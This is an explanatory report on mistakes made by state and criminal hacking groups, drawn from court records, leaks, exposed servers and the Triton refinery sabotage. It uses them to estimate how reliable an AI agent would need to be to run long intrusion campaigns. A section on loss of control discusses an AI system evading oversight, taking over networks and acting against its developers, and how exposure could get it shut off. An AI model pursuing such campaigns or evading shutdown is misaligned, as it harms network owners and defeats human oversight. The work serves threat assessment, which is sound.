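# Operational mistakes by state and criminal hackers, and the reliability an AI agent would need to match them

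## What counts as a mistake in a hacking campaign

State intelligence services, military units and criminal groups break into computer networks to steal information, extort money or damage equipment. People still do much of this work by hand, often from another country, with an incomplete picture of the network and no sure way of knowing whether anyone is watching. They mistype commands, misjudge situations and forget steps. Some of these mistakes cause a delay of a few seconds, while others have given investigators a hacker's name or wasted months of preparation. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and issues the commands, have begun to do parts of this work, so the record of human mistakes is now also useful for judging how reliable an intruder has to be.

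An operator is the person or AI agent issuing commands inside someone else's network. A campaign is all the work towards one objective against one target, from first access to the final result. MITRE, an American non-profit, uses the word more broadly in *Campaigns*, its public list of known intrusions, where one entry can cover victims in ten countries. That usage suits analysts who track groups, but it makes successes and failures hard to count, because a team that robs thirty of its forty victims fits neither category. A step is one necessary stage of a campaign, such as gaining another account or reaching another machine.

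### An ordinary intrusion, step by step

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, and the intruder starts doing what they came for only in the last. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods, is more detailed. Its April 2026 release lists 15 goals an intruder may pursue in a company network and 222 techniques for pursuing them (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Five steps are enough to follow an invented case in which a team wants to know what price a shipyard will bid for a government contract.

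The team first tries to gain access. It rents a server and writes an email that seems to come from a trade association, attaching a document that installs a remote-control program when opened. The document may crash on the shipyard's version of the software, the email may go to someone who left the company last year, or the team may save money by reusing a server from an attack on another firm.

After a purchasing clerk opens the document, the operator has to find out which machines are on the network, what they do, and who may log in to them. Typing errors are common at this point. *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (2021) reports on 4,439 commands logged from 50 trainees in practice games. In eight cases a trainee scanned an address that was wrong by one digit, and in nine others the address was outside the practice network. In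 a real intrusion, a one-digit error can cause the operator to scan a stranger's machine.

The clerk's account cannot open the bid files, so the operator needs higher privileges, either from an administrator's password that someone left exposed or from a flaw in the machine's software. An attack on a flaw has to match the exact version of the software. *Lessons learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (Alata, Nicomette and colleagues, 2007) describes an intruder on a honeypot, a machine that researchers put online as bait, who looked up the system's version and then launched an attack that did not fit it, so the attack failed. A worse mismatch can crash the machine and bring a technician to look at it.

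With an administrator's account, the operator moves from machine to machine until they find the server with the bid files. At each login they might enter wrong passwords until the account locks, or cut the connection they rely on. Operation Wocao, an espionage campaign that MITRE lists as the work of suspected Chinese operators, is named after something one of them typed, possibly in frustration at losing access to a machine. The same operators broke into government bodies and companies in about a dozen industries.

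Finally, the operator copies the files, packs them into an archive and sends them out. The packing can fill the server's disk, or the files can turn out to be out of date. The final step is harder in sabotage, because the attackers' software has to do something precise to equipment they may never have seen. In the attack on a petrochemical plant that MITRE lists as Triton, a fault in the malware tripped the plant's safety system, which led to the intrusion being discovered.

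The operator also has to hide throughout all five steps. The habits for doing this are called operational security, or opsec. In 24 of the 38 intrusions that Alata and colleagues studied, the intruder left a readable list of their commands on the machine.

### Three classes of error

Psychologists sort errors by cause. In James Reason's 1990 scheme, which the survey *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) reproduces, a slip is a good plan carried out badly and a mistake is a bad plan carried out well. The off-by-one address was a slip, and the attack on the wrong software version was a mistake. But the cause of an error matters less than its consequence when judging how much error a campaign can withstand, so "mistake" and "error" can both keep their everyday meanings here.

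A recoverable error is a failure that the operator can retry or work around without damaging the campaign. For example, the operator in the shipyard swaps two letters in the name of a file server, gets an error message and types the name again.

An exposing error reveals the operator's identity, tools or servers to outsiders, whether or not it stops the campaign. Suppose a team steals a shipyard's bid prices on schedule and unnoticed, but one member rented the server with an email address he also uses on a football forum. Two years later, a researcher could find the address on the forum and connect him to the theft.

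After a campaign-ending error, the operator can no longer reach the objective in that network. For example, the operator tests a new program on the shipyard's file server on a Monday morning and crashes the server. The shipyard's technicians find the program, disconnect the network and rebuild it, and the bidding closes before the team can get back in.

An error is either recoverable or campaign-ending, depending on whether the team can still reach its objective. Either kind can also cause exposure. The crash on Monday morning ended the campaign and left the technicians with a copy of the team's program. The swapped letters were recoverable, but if the mistyped name had belonged to a real machine outside the shipyard, its owner might have found the team's address in the logs.

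Which class an error falls into depends partly on the defenders. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin's security team dealt with three malicious emails from what it judged to be one attacker. The first two, sent a day apart, used a flaw in a document reader that was already public. The third, on 23 March, was on paper far more dangerous: it used a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor any defender had known about, and it had a new sender, new recipients and a new subject. But the attacker had connected to the webmail service from the same address as for the second email, and the backdoor inside was the same as in both earlier ones, as was the server it would report to. The defenders had all of that on file, and Hutchins and colleagues report that they blocked the attempt on delivery. Against a company that kept no such file, the same economy would have cost the attacker nothing. (The account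 comes from the defenders, who were also arguing for their method.)

A mistake that gets hackers detected does not necessarily end their campaign. The Chinese group APT41 broke into at least six US state government networks between May 2021 and February 2022. According to MITRE, in at least two cases it broke in again after the victims had cleaned up.

Exposure comes in degrees. In the conference talk *OopsSec*, Bar, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, scored state-backed groups on ten kinds of exposure, with up to ten points for each. Revealing the group's country of origin earns three points, and revealing its full identity earns ten. A group that he places in Gaza scored 47 out of 100. It left the stolen data of about 7,800 victims on open servers, where anyone could download it, according to SafeBreach's *OopSec* (2022). Another company had published the group's lapses in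 2017, and Bar found it still operating in 2023. By the definitions above, the group had made exposing errors for years without making a campaign-ending one.

### Four levels of reliability

There are at least four ways to measure how reliable human hackers are, because one can count mistakes by keystroke, command, step or campaign. *Battle Ground* (2023), a study of players in hacking contests, covers keystrokes, commands and the ATT&CK technique that a run of commands adds up to, which is roughly a step.

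People often make typing mistakes. Alata and colleagues found them in 26 of the 38 intrusions they studied. They counted a mistake whenever the intruder pressed backspace, so the figure omits uncorrected typos and includes some changes of mind. Few of these errors matter in themselves, though the contest researchers suggest that a rise above a person's usual rate is a sign of fatigue or frustration. They also speculate that keystrokes, timing and workflow together might identify an individual, so an otherwise harmless typing habit could expose a hacker.

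At the command level, a mistake is an instruction that didn't do what the operator wanted. Trainees entered those 17 wrong addresses in 240 uses of the scanning tool, or about 7%, and a scan can fail in other ways too.

The step level asks whether the operator got there in the end, after however many tries, and here intruders of similar clumsiness come apart. The honeypot's firewall blocked ordinary web downloads and left another way of bringing in files open. About 70% of the intruders never got their software onto the machine. They left, came back hours or days later and typed the same failing command, some of them several times. The intruders in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (2021), another honeypot study, made plenty of typos too. When a download failed, however, they tended to fetch the software from a second source or try another method. (When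 the honeypot refused a command outright or answered with an insult, most of them just repeated it.)

At the campaign level, the only measure is whether the team reached its objective. A team that often mistypes or runs commands that fail can still do well by this measure, mostly because it can try again. If one command in five fails and the operator tries each up to three times, all three tries fail less than once in a hundred. That holds only if the tries are independent. For the intruders at the firewall they weren't, since whatever had blocked the first attempt also blocked the fourth. A team with a high rate of failed commands succeeds in its campaigns mainly by seeing why something failed and doing something else. It also helps to have more time and a network with several routes to the same files.

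However, retries can give an intruder away. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, a short post by a security practitioner, points out that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start an investigation, and that this becomes more likely as the intruder spreads to more machines. He adds that it depends on how much of their own network the defenders can see, which they often can't control. So a failed command does the intruder little harm unless somebody reads the logs, in which case it may start an investigation.

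The number of steps in a campaign also depends partly on how they are counted. The shipyard intrusion had five, but an analyst who counts each new machine separately might find thirty. The success rate an operator needs at each step therefore depends on the counting method.

### Why the human record matters for AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need to be able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, among other things. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Scenarios in which such a system takes over computer networks assume that it can run long campaigns. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the think tank IAPS, puts the required ability at the level of today's top criminal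 groups or state-affiliated teams.

If human teams that err at every level still reach their objectives, an AI should not have to be faultless either. The fair standard is a reliability baseline, meaning the rate of success and error that human teams achieve. One objection to these scenarios is that the AI would have to get through a long operation without a mistake, and AI models make mistakes all the time. In support of that premise, Hutchins and colleagues write that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", and Bejtlich needs only one sign of the intruder. But both were advising defenders, and neither describes intruders who never err. The attackers in the Lockheed Martin paper try repeatedly and adjust after each failure. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), another post on his TaoSecurity blog, Bejtlich grants that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and forever, and asks how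 long they can last before the defender notices.

That would lower the bar without removing it. Among the failings of AI agents in the same safety report, as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises it, are irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and failing to recover from simple errors without human help. Human operators issue irrelevant commands too. The failure to recover is the serious one, because recovery is what human teams live on. (The report dates from February 2026, and models have changed since.)

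The comparison may also make an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes look better than it should, because an error that exposes the system could end its campaign when a similar error would not end a human team's. An officer named in a foreign indictment can keep working from their own country, but the AI system may be shut off as soon as its developers notice. A criminal group that uses an AI agent as a tool is in much the same position as one that uses people.

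### What the evidence can see

No single kind of evidence covers all four levels. Court records, leaks and servers that the attackers left open are the best evidence of errors that expose the hackers, and sometimes show the operators' names and working habits, but they cover only teams that somebody caught. Technical post-mortems explain how a particular theft or act of sabotage went wrong, but usually cover only what happened inside the victim's network. Incident-response logs, which investigators collect after a break-in, preserve failed commands and retries from real intrusions, but rarely the keystrokes. Honeypots and experiments record nearly everything an operator types, but their weakness is the people they attract. Alata and colleagues judged most visitors to their honeypot to be beginners running other people's programs, and trainees in a game risk nothing by being noticed. Campaign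 statistics count outcomes and contain little information about the commands behind them. They also rely on what victims and investigators choose to publish, so they omit intrusions that nobody noticed.

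## Mistakes that identified the operators, from court records, leaks and exposed servers

Most of what the public knows about individual state hackers comes from the hackers' own mistakes. In the best-documented cases, they used private accounts for work, left identifying traces in their software and files, used one account or computer for several jobs, or left a server open to anyone who found it. It is usually easy to establish how a group gave itself away, because the people who caught it wanted to publicize it, but harder to find out how much the mistake harmed the group.

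### Private accounts and nicknames

APT1 is the American security company Mandiant's name for a Chinese espionage group. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a well-resourced intruder that keeps coming back. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) counts 141 victims since 2006 and hundreds of terabytes of stolen data. Where Mandiant could measure it, the group's access to a victim's network lasted 356 days on average, and nearly five years in one case.

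The operators took little care to hide where they were. Over two years, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 logins by them to the group's own servers. The remote-control program they used automatically passes on the user's keyboard setting, which was Simplified Chinese in 97% of the sessions. Of the 832 IP addresses they logged in from, 817 were in China. Mandiant traced the activity to four networks in Shanghai, two of them in the district where Unit 61398 of the Chinese army has a twelve-storey building. It considered one other explanation possible but unlikely, that a second, secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

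Three of the operators could also be distinguished as individuals. According to Softpedia's *Hackers Working for Chinese Military*, one who called himself UglyGorilla asked a professor at China's National Defense University in 2004 whether China had a cyber army like the American one. He later registered domain names for the group, and in 2007 he signed a piece of its malware with his nickname and the date. A second, DOTA, registered dozens of email accounts for sending malicious messages and gave a Shanghai phone number. Mother Jones' *Meet the 3 Chinese Hackers Pwned by Mandiant* (2013) adds that DOTA's answers to the accounts' security questions were often some version of "Harry" and "Poter". The third, SuperHard, put his name in his code and disclosed that he was in the same Shanghai district as the unit. Mandiant called all this "poor operational security choices". Zetter's *How the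 Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be* identifies UglyGorilla as Wang Dong and SuperHard as Mei Qiang.

These slips did the group no visible harm for years. UglyGorilla signed his program in 2007, and Mandiant did not publish its report until 2013. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into the networks of at least 17 new victims.

Car registrations exposed officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In October 2018 the Dutch and British authorities named four officers and accused them of trying to hack the headquarters of the world's chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, looked the four up in a Russian database of car owners and found that one had registered his car at the address of his military unit. It then searched for other cars registered there. *How a Blunder Unmasked 305 Russian GRU Agents*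 (Dettmer, 2018) reports that the search identified 305 agents, and that security analysts said the officers had used the address to avoid traffic fines, including fines for drunken driving.

In two cases from 2025, prosecutors allege similar mistakes by criminal hackers. In June, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a complaint against Kai West, a British man, accusing him of being IntelBroker, a prominent seller of stolen data since 2023. According to the complaint, IntelBroker sold an undercover officer a stolen access key for bitcoin, and investigators traced the payment to an account that West had opened with his own provisional driving licence. French police had arrested him that February. In September, prosecutors in New Jersey charged Thalha Jubair, a 19-year-old Londoner, over his alleged part in about 120 intrusions by the extortion group Scattered Spider. They say somebody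 used cryptocurrency from a server he controlled to buy gift cards for computer games and for meals delivered to his block of flats. British police had arrested him two days before the charges.

### Traces in software, files and logs

In 2016 the GRU broke into the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and published what it had stolen. EuRepoC's *APT28* (2023), a profile from a European research consortium, attributes the operation to Fancy Bear, also called APT28, the GRU's best-known hacking group. To hide its role, the GRU invented Guccifer 2.0, a supposed Romanian hacker who claimed to have acted alone.

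Guccifer 2.0 published his first documents in June 2016, and within a day readers noticed that one had last been saved under a Russian user name, the first name and patronymic of the founder of the Soviet secret police. When the US Justice Department indicted twelve GRU officers in July 2018, prosecutors alleged that someone had used a Moscow server belonging to a GRU unit to search for several odd English phrases a few hours before the same phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first blog post.

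The best-known slip involved a VPN, a service that hides the user's own address. Guccifer 2.0 normally used one, but in March 2018, more than a year after the election, the Daily Beast reported from unnamed sources that he had once forgotten to switch it on before logging in to an American social media company. The company's logs recorded a Moscow address, which US investigators used to identify a particular GRU officer. These errors discredited the cover story, but the GRU had kept publishing stolen documents through the summer and autumn of 2016.

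Hackers can also expose themselves when they test their malware. Infy, an Iranian state group, has spied on opponents of the Islamic regime since 2007. Among the files it had stolen, Bar found some from a computer in Iran that probably belonged to the hackers. They had apparently infected it to test a booby-trapped Word document, and its files had gone to the same server as the victims' files. The document's name referred to an opposition leader, which hints at the kind of person they meant to target.

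### One account or computer for several jobs

In November 2014 hackers stole films and internal documents from Sony Pictures and then disabled thousands of its computers, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about North Korea's leader. In 2016 hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and in 2017 the extortion program WannaCry spread worldwide. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement to a court in Los Angeles, attributes all three attacks to one group working for the North Korean government. The evidence came from about 100 search warrants for about 1,000 email and social media accounts, and from about 85 formal requests to other countries.

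The trail to Park Jin Hyok begins with his ordinary paid work as a programmer at Chosun Expo, a front company of the North Korean government. For some time between 2011 and 2013 he worked in the Chinese port of Dalian, where the company's programmers took on harmless projects for clients around the world. He used email accounts under his own name for these projects. The group used separate accounts for hacking, under the invented name Kim Hyon Woo.

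The hackers made small mistakes in keeping Park's accounts separate from those of the invented Kim. One of Park's work accounts had several connections to a similarly named Kim account. Someone had used that Kim account to set up other accounts, or had opened them on the same computer. Shields counts at least three of these other accounts, and the group had used each against several victims, including Sony and Bangladesh Bank. The hackers had to keep every pair of accounts apart for years, because an investigator could link them from a few lapses.

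Shields also finds that the programs used against Sony and the banks shared sections of code and encryption keys, and that WannaCry had similar overlaps with them. Shared code is weaker evidence by itself, since programmers copy one another, but here it is consistent with the evidence from the accounts. The statement only had to show probable cause for an arrest, and no defence lawyer has challenged it at trial.

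APT35, an Iranian espionage group, carefully separated its online identities, but a leak from inside Iran's intelligence apparatus still exposed them. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* describes dozens of disposable aliases, each renting a cheap server and paying through an anonymous cryptocurrency service. To an outsider, they would have looked like unconnected hobbyists. But the office's records matched each alias to an assignment and a supervisor's check. The records also led DomainTools to conclude that APT35 was behind Moses Staff, a group with a much more theatrical public image. Because the office's own records linked the aliases, the operators may have made no mistakes online.

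An intrusion in early 2026 looked like the work of Chaos, a criminal ransomware operation. *Muddying the Tracks* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7, links it with moderate confidence to MuddyWater, a group that works for Iran's intelligence ministry. The intruders took some trouble over the disguise, even contacting the victim's staff over Microsoft Teams. But they left evidence that investigators could connect to MuddyWater, including the digital certificate used to sign the malware and the servers that controlled it.

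Huntress sells a program that watches its customers' computers for intruders. In July 2025, a criminal installed it on the computer they used for attacks. According to Huntress' *How an Attacker's Blunder Gave Us a Rare Look*, the hacker was trying out another company's security software when they clicked on a Huntress advertisement and started a free trial. Malware on the machine set off alerts, and the analysts who investigated them recognised the computer's name from several earlier incidents.

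The hacker's browser history then showed the analysts what they had been doing since late May. They mostly researched banks, and on many days they were active for 12 to 14 hours. The analysts also examined the infrastructure that the hacker worked from and found signs of access to more than 2,400 user accounts within two weeks, many of which Huntress had already caught by other means. On the last recorded day the hacker twice started a tool in the wrong way, looked for help on a researcher's blog and found a script there that did the job more easily. So the record of one exposing error also contains several recoverable ones. Then the data stopped, possibly because the hacker had noticed and removed the program. Huntress mentions no arrest. (After questions from readers about privacy, the company added a note explaining that watching for malicious activity is what such programs are for.)

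### Servers left open

Some web servers list the contents of a folder to anyone who visits. Security companies search the internet for such folders, and hackers leave many of them open on the servers where they keep tools and stolen data.

ITG18 is IBM's name for an Iranian group that spies on dissidents, journalists and academics, and on targets such as US politicians and covid researchers. In 2020 IBM's researchers found one of its open folders during routine checks. For about a week the operators uploaded stolen data there, along with more than four hours of recordings of their own screens. Emerson and Wikoff call these training videos in *The Kitten that Charmed Me*. An operator shows how to set up continuous monitoring of a victim's mailbox and how to copy data out of several webmail services. Some of the operators' invented accounts are visible on the screen.

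The group had been active since at least 2017 and had made mistakes before. Emerson and Wikoff's summary of its work includes the line "loads of repeat mistakes". They also show one server that exposed the names of targets and another that ran outdated software and displayed what may be a ransomware note. If they are right about the note, criminals had locked the spies' server.

Infy was much harder to watch. Researchers discovered it in May 2015, when it had about 350 victims in 35 countries. By July they had taken over the fixed set of domains its malware reported to and cut the group off. By 2017 the group was back with malware that kept changing the domains it reported to and accepted only servers that could prove they belonged to the group. For the next five years, Bar says, outsiders could do little except publish descriptions of the malware. He considers Infy the best of the groups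 he studied at hiding its operations.

In 2022 Bar found the weak point in how the operators retrieved stolen files, which they downloaded from a server through a page with a guessable password. His team copied everything that arrived on the server over four months, including 1,800 files taken in a single day from a human rights activist in Iran. The operators had put nearly all their effort into protecting the link between victim and server, and very little into protecting the link between the server and their office.

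The two best-documented cases of 2026 involve groups that governments had named long before. In January, Hunt.io, a company that looks for attackers' servers, found an open folder on a rented server in Arizona. *Operation Roundish* (2026), its account of the find, describes 61 files, including software for stealing mail from webmail users and a list of the commands an operator had typed. The commands show that the operator was interested in the mail server of Ukraine's State Migration Service. Hunt.io attributes the Arizona server to Fancy Bear with medium to high confidence.

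On 16 March, Ctrl-Alt-Intel, a collective of British and American researchers, reported a second open folder on the same machine in *FancyBear Exposed* (2026). According to VPNCentral's *Fancy Bear server exposure reveals stolen credentials* (2026), the collective found more than 2,800 stolen emails there, along with over 240 sets of login details and more than 140 rules that silently forwarded victims' mail to the hackers. Satter (2026), who reviewed the data for Reuters, reports that by Ctrl-Alt-Intel's count the hackers broke into at least 284 mailboxes between September 2024 and March 2026. More than 170 belonged to Ukrainian prosecutors and investigators, and at least 67 to the Romanian Air Force.

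Satter asked two outside experts about the hackers. Both agreed that they had ties to Moscow, but one could not confirm that they were Fancy Bear and the other disputed it. The open folders exposed the entire operation, including the commands the hackers typed, but left some doubt about who ran it.

Ukraine's computer emergency team had publicly linked this server to Fancy Bear in September 2024, and according to HEAL Security (2026) the hackers kept using it for more than 500 days after that. Ctrl-Alt-Intel's count of hacked mailboxes also begins in September 2024, so the public warning doesn't seem to have slowed the thefts much, if at all.

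Ctrl-Alt-Intel published *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) twelve days before its Fancy Bear post. The exposed server was in the Netherlands and held three control programs that MuddyWater had written for itself, according to SOC Prime's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026). SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) lists targets in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States. The attribution to MuddyWater has some independent support. In *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly* (2026), k3yp0d, a researcher with access to data from the security company SentinelOne, had also seen the group using Tsundere, a remote-control program from the criminal market, but could not share the data. In some of those cases, a Tsundere infection led to an operator working on the machine from a server that MuddyWater was already known to use.

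Criminals also leave folders open. CloudSEK's *Access for Sale* describes the server of a Russian-speaking broker who broke into organisations in more than a dozen countries. In several cases, ransomware gangs claimed the same victims within weeks, which suggests that the broker had sold them access. The broker later turned to Ukrainian defence and aerospace targets, which blurs the line between criminal and state work. SOCRadar (2026) found 8,436 files in an open folder on a control server in Moscow. A connected server in Slovenia went down in July 2026, but SOCRadar listed the Moscow folder as still active.

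### What the groups did next

The table sets the main cases side by side. "At work" means the time from the earliest known activity until the discovery.

| Who | Error | Discovery | At work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 (China) | Nicknames in malware, private accounts, logins from Shanghai | Mandiant, 2013 | 7 years | About three months' quiet, then a partial return |
| GRU (Russia) | Login without VPN, Russian user name in a file, cars registered at the unit | Readers, reporters and US prosecutors, 2016–18 | At least 12 years | Still running long campaigns in 2025 |
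| Park's group (North Korea) | Work and hacking accounts connected | FBI, charges in 2018 | At least 4 years | Park out of reach, North Korean thefts continued |
| ITG18 (Iran) | Open server with training videos | IBM, 2020 | At least 3 years | Operators closed the folder; more mistakes |
| Infy (Iran) | Fixed domain names | Researchers, 2015 | 8 years | Cut off, back by 2017 |
| Infy (Iran) | Guessable password | Bar, 2022 | 15 years | Still active in 2023 |
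| Fancy Bear (Russia; attribution disputed) | Two open folders on a server already named in public | Hunt.io and Ctrl-Alt-Intel, 2026 | About 16 months on this server | No known end |
| MuddyWater (Iran) | Open server | Ctrl-Alt-Intel, 2026 | 9 years | No known end |
| Unknown criminal | Installed security software on a machine with a known name | Huntress, 2025 | Unknown | Contact lost, no known arrest |
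| Kai West (alleged) | Bitcoin account under his own name | US investigators, charges in 2025 | About 2 years | Arrested in France |
| Thalha Jubair (alleged) | Ransom money spent on deliveries to his home | US investigators, charges in 2025 | At least 3 years | Arrested in London |

None of the state groups in the table stopped for good because of its exposure, though several lost time. When Mandiant published more than 3,000 technical details that defenders could use to recognise APT1, it hoped only to "temporarily increase the costs" of the group's work. It also expected the group to change its methods and become harder to follow. In May 2013 the New York Times reported, citing Mandiant, that the hackers had gone quiet for about three months and were now working at 60 to 70% of their earlier level.

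Losing equipment did less harm to other groups. In March 2019, a year before the training videos, Microsoft won a court order that let it take control of 99 of ITG18's domain names. Three weeks later the group was using a new domain name that differed from one of the lost ones only by one letter and the ending. Infy lost its servers in 2015 and took up to two years to return, with much better software.

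Most groups fixed very little. The Gaza group whose victims' data was publicly accessible in 2022 moved its server to Amsterdam three weeks after Bar's public talk on it and closed the open folder. But it kept its encryption password and its way of naming files, so Bar could still guess where new ones would be. Sharp Panda, a Chinese group that spies on governments in Southeast Asia, wrote its victims' data to a publicly readable file in June 2021. In January 2022 anyone could still download the data from a file with the same name.

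The GRU received the most publicity, but its Unit 26165, which includes Fancy Bear, kept operating after the 2018 indictments. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies from several countries warned that the unit had been running a campaign against logistics and technology companies for more than two years, partly with methods that earlier reports had described. MITRE's *MuddyWater* dates that group's activity from 2017. American and British agencies named the group in U.S. Cyber Command's *Iranian Government-Sponsored Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against Global Government and Commercial Networks* (2022), and it was also still breaking into networks four years later.

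But a group can survive the failure of one of its campaigns. The officers in The Hague never got into the chemical weapons watchdog's network, because Dutch intelligence caught them in a car park next to the building with their equipment in the boot. When researchers took over Infy's domain names, the group lost contact with the computers it had infected. The effect of an identifying error also depends on when it is discovered. If defenders notice it while the intruders are still at work, they can throw the intruders out, and the error then ends the campaign as well. APT1's nicknames and Park's email accounts came to light years after most of the thefts they helped to explain, too late to prevent those thefts.

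Sometimes a whole team disappears. In November 2017 US prosecutors charged three men connected to Boyusec, a Chinese security company that anonymous bloggers had already named as the business behind the hacking group APT3. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shut down that same month. Its staff may well have found similar work elsewhere, in which case analysts would probably have tracked them under another name. Groups that seem to survive are also hard to trace, because "the group carried on" can mean that the same people kept working or only that new hackers inherited their software. For North Korea, it is safe to say only that the hacking continued. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korean hackers, but that doesn't show that Park's colleagues were involved.

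Exposure has rarely ended a state group's work, but it has sometimes ended a particular operation. An error that reveals a state team's identity after the theft therefore has little effect on its success rate, while one that alerts the victim in time can make the whole campaign fail.

### Why police caught some of them

West and Jubair made mistakes no worse than UglyGorilla's or Park's, but they lived in places where the police would act on an American request. AP's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) notes that Park is thought to be in North Korea, which is not going to hand him over. Shields writes that he seems to have returned there by 2014, before the attack on Sony. The Dutch caught the officers in The Hague but put them on a plane to Moscow because they had come on diplomatic passports. The SSL Store's *Bungled Man-in-the-Middle Attack Ends up Getting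 7 Russians Indicted* reports that the US then charged seven GRU officers in October 2018.

Working for a state does not by itself protect a hacker from arrest abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in Milan at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accuse him of breaking into universities to steal covid research for Shanghai's state security bureau. His lawyer said he was the wrong man. If the accusation is true, he had the same kind of employer as APT1's operators but made the mistake of travelling abroad.

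Criminals whose own authorities leave them alone can be just as safe as spies. Bar studied an Iranian gang that stole credit card details through fake payment apps and ran its business in Telegram groups that outsiders could read. He found one member's name, bank account number and home address. When he checked again in May 2023, the gang was still at work in a new chat group, and its software was still on an open server.

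Unlike criminals, state hackers have an employer that can replace exposed staff and servers. Mandiant estimated that APT1 had at least dozens of human operators, possibly hundreds, with more than 1,000 servers and the support of linguists and technicians. An organisation like that can move a publicly named officer to a desk job, rent another server and keep paying its staff. If prosecutors are right, IntelBroker was one young man whose buyers knew him by a single nickname, and there was nobody to take over his work after his arrest.

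## Sabotage and theft spoiled by the attackers' own errors

State teams whose cover failed usually already had the data they wanted, but other mistakes have kept attackers from achieving their goal. In several of the most ambitious operations on record, a team spent months getting into position, and then a fault in its own software or paperwork spoiled the attack or alerted someone who could stop it. Engineers and investigators have since analyzed these operations, so what the attackers wanted can be compared with what they got.

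### Triton at a Saudi refinery

A refinery has safety controllers, separate from the computers that run it, that shut the process down if a pressure or temperature passes its limit. Triton is malware for one such controller, the Triconex, made by the French company Schneider Electric. In 2017 attackers installed Triton on Triconex controllers at Petro Rabigh, a complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast that E&E News calls one of the biggest of its kind in the world.

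The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the charges that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2022 against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. No court has tested the charges, but they give the most complete public account of the attack. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* goes through them step by step.

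According to the indictment, the attackers entered the company's office network in May 2017. They moved to a server that stored the plant's past measurements, where they read the safety controllers' records. They then used stolen passwords to get into an engineer's workstation connected to the controllers, installed a backdoor and studied how the workstation and controllers communicated. Each controller had a physical key that had to be in the "program" position before anyone could load new code, and staff had left some of the keys in that position. The malware also used a flaw in older Triconex models that Schneider later patched, according to SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices*.

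In June the attackers loaded an early version of Triton onto one controller. Within minutes the controller's own checks detected a fault and shut the refinery down.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports a January 2019 conference talk by Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the later shutdown. He said that Schneider had examined the system, blamed a mechanical fault and declared it fit for use, despite "a number of big red flags". Schneider replied that none of its staff had been on site. It said that the customer had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting their power had erased the memory that might have shown an attack. Schneider tested the parts, found nothing wrong and sent them back. Either way, nobody recognised an attack, and the attackers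 kept their access for another two months.

The attackers used the time to adapt Triton to the exact model of controller. The new version spread from one controller to others for several hours. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, two emergency systems shut down part of the complex at 7.43 p.m. on 4 August, although the engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Gutmanis counts six affected controllers, and Dark Reading's 2019 article gives the date as 7 August. This time the company suspected hackers, and the investigators it called in found the malware.

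The malware probably failed because of a safeguard against broken hardware. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the American industrial security company Dragos, explains that the controller takes a processor out of service if its results differ from those of the other two. CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems* reports that investigators from FireEye, another security company, found that the code on the redundant processors had failed a comparison of this kind, and the controllers went into their safe state.

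The attackers seem not to have understood the controllers well enough. They had copied parts of Schneider's own software to communicate with the controllers, and Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack* reports that FireEye's researchers found typing errors and gaps in the copy. SecurityWeek suggests these gaps may have caused the failure.

Andrew Kling, Schneider's director of cybersecurity, told Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) that the Triton malware contained a mistake and that the shutdown was probably unintended. He thought nobody would have noticed the malware without that mistake. Prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted the safety system to look normal while the plant ran in a dangerous state, to cause damage and injuries. The best evidence that they wanted more than a shutdown is that they had already reached the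 ordinary control system and could have stopped the plant from there, a point that Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* takes from FireEye. FireEye itself, as quoted by The Washington Times (2017), had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage.

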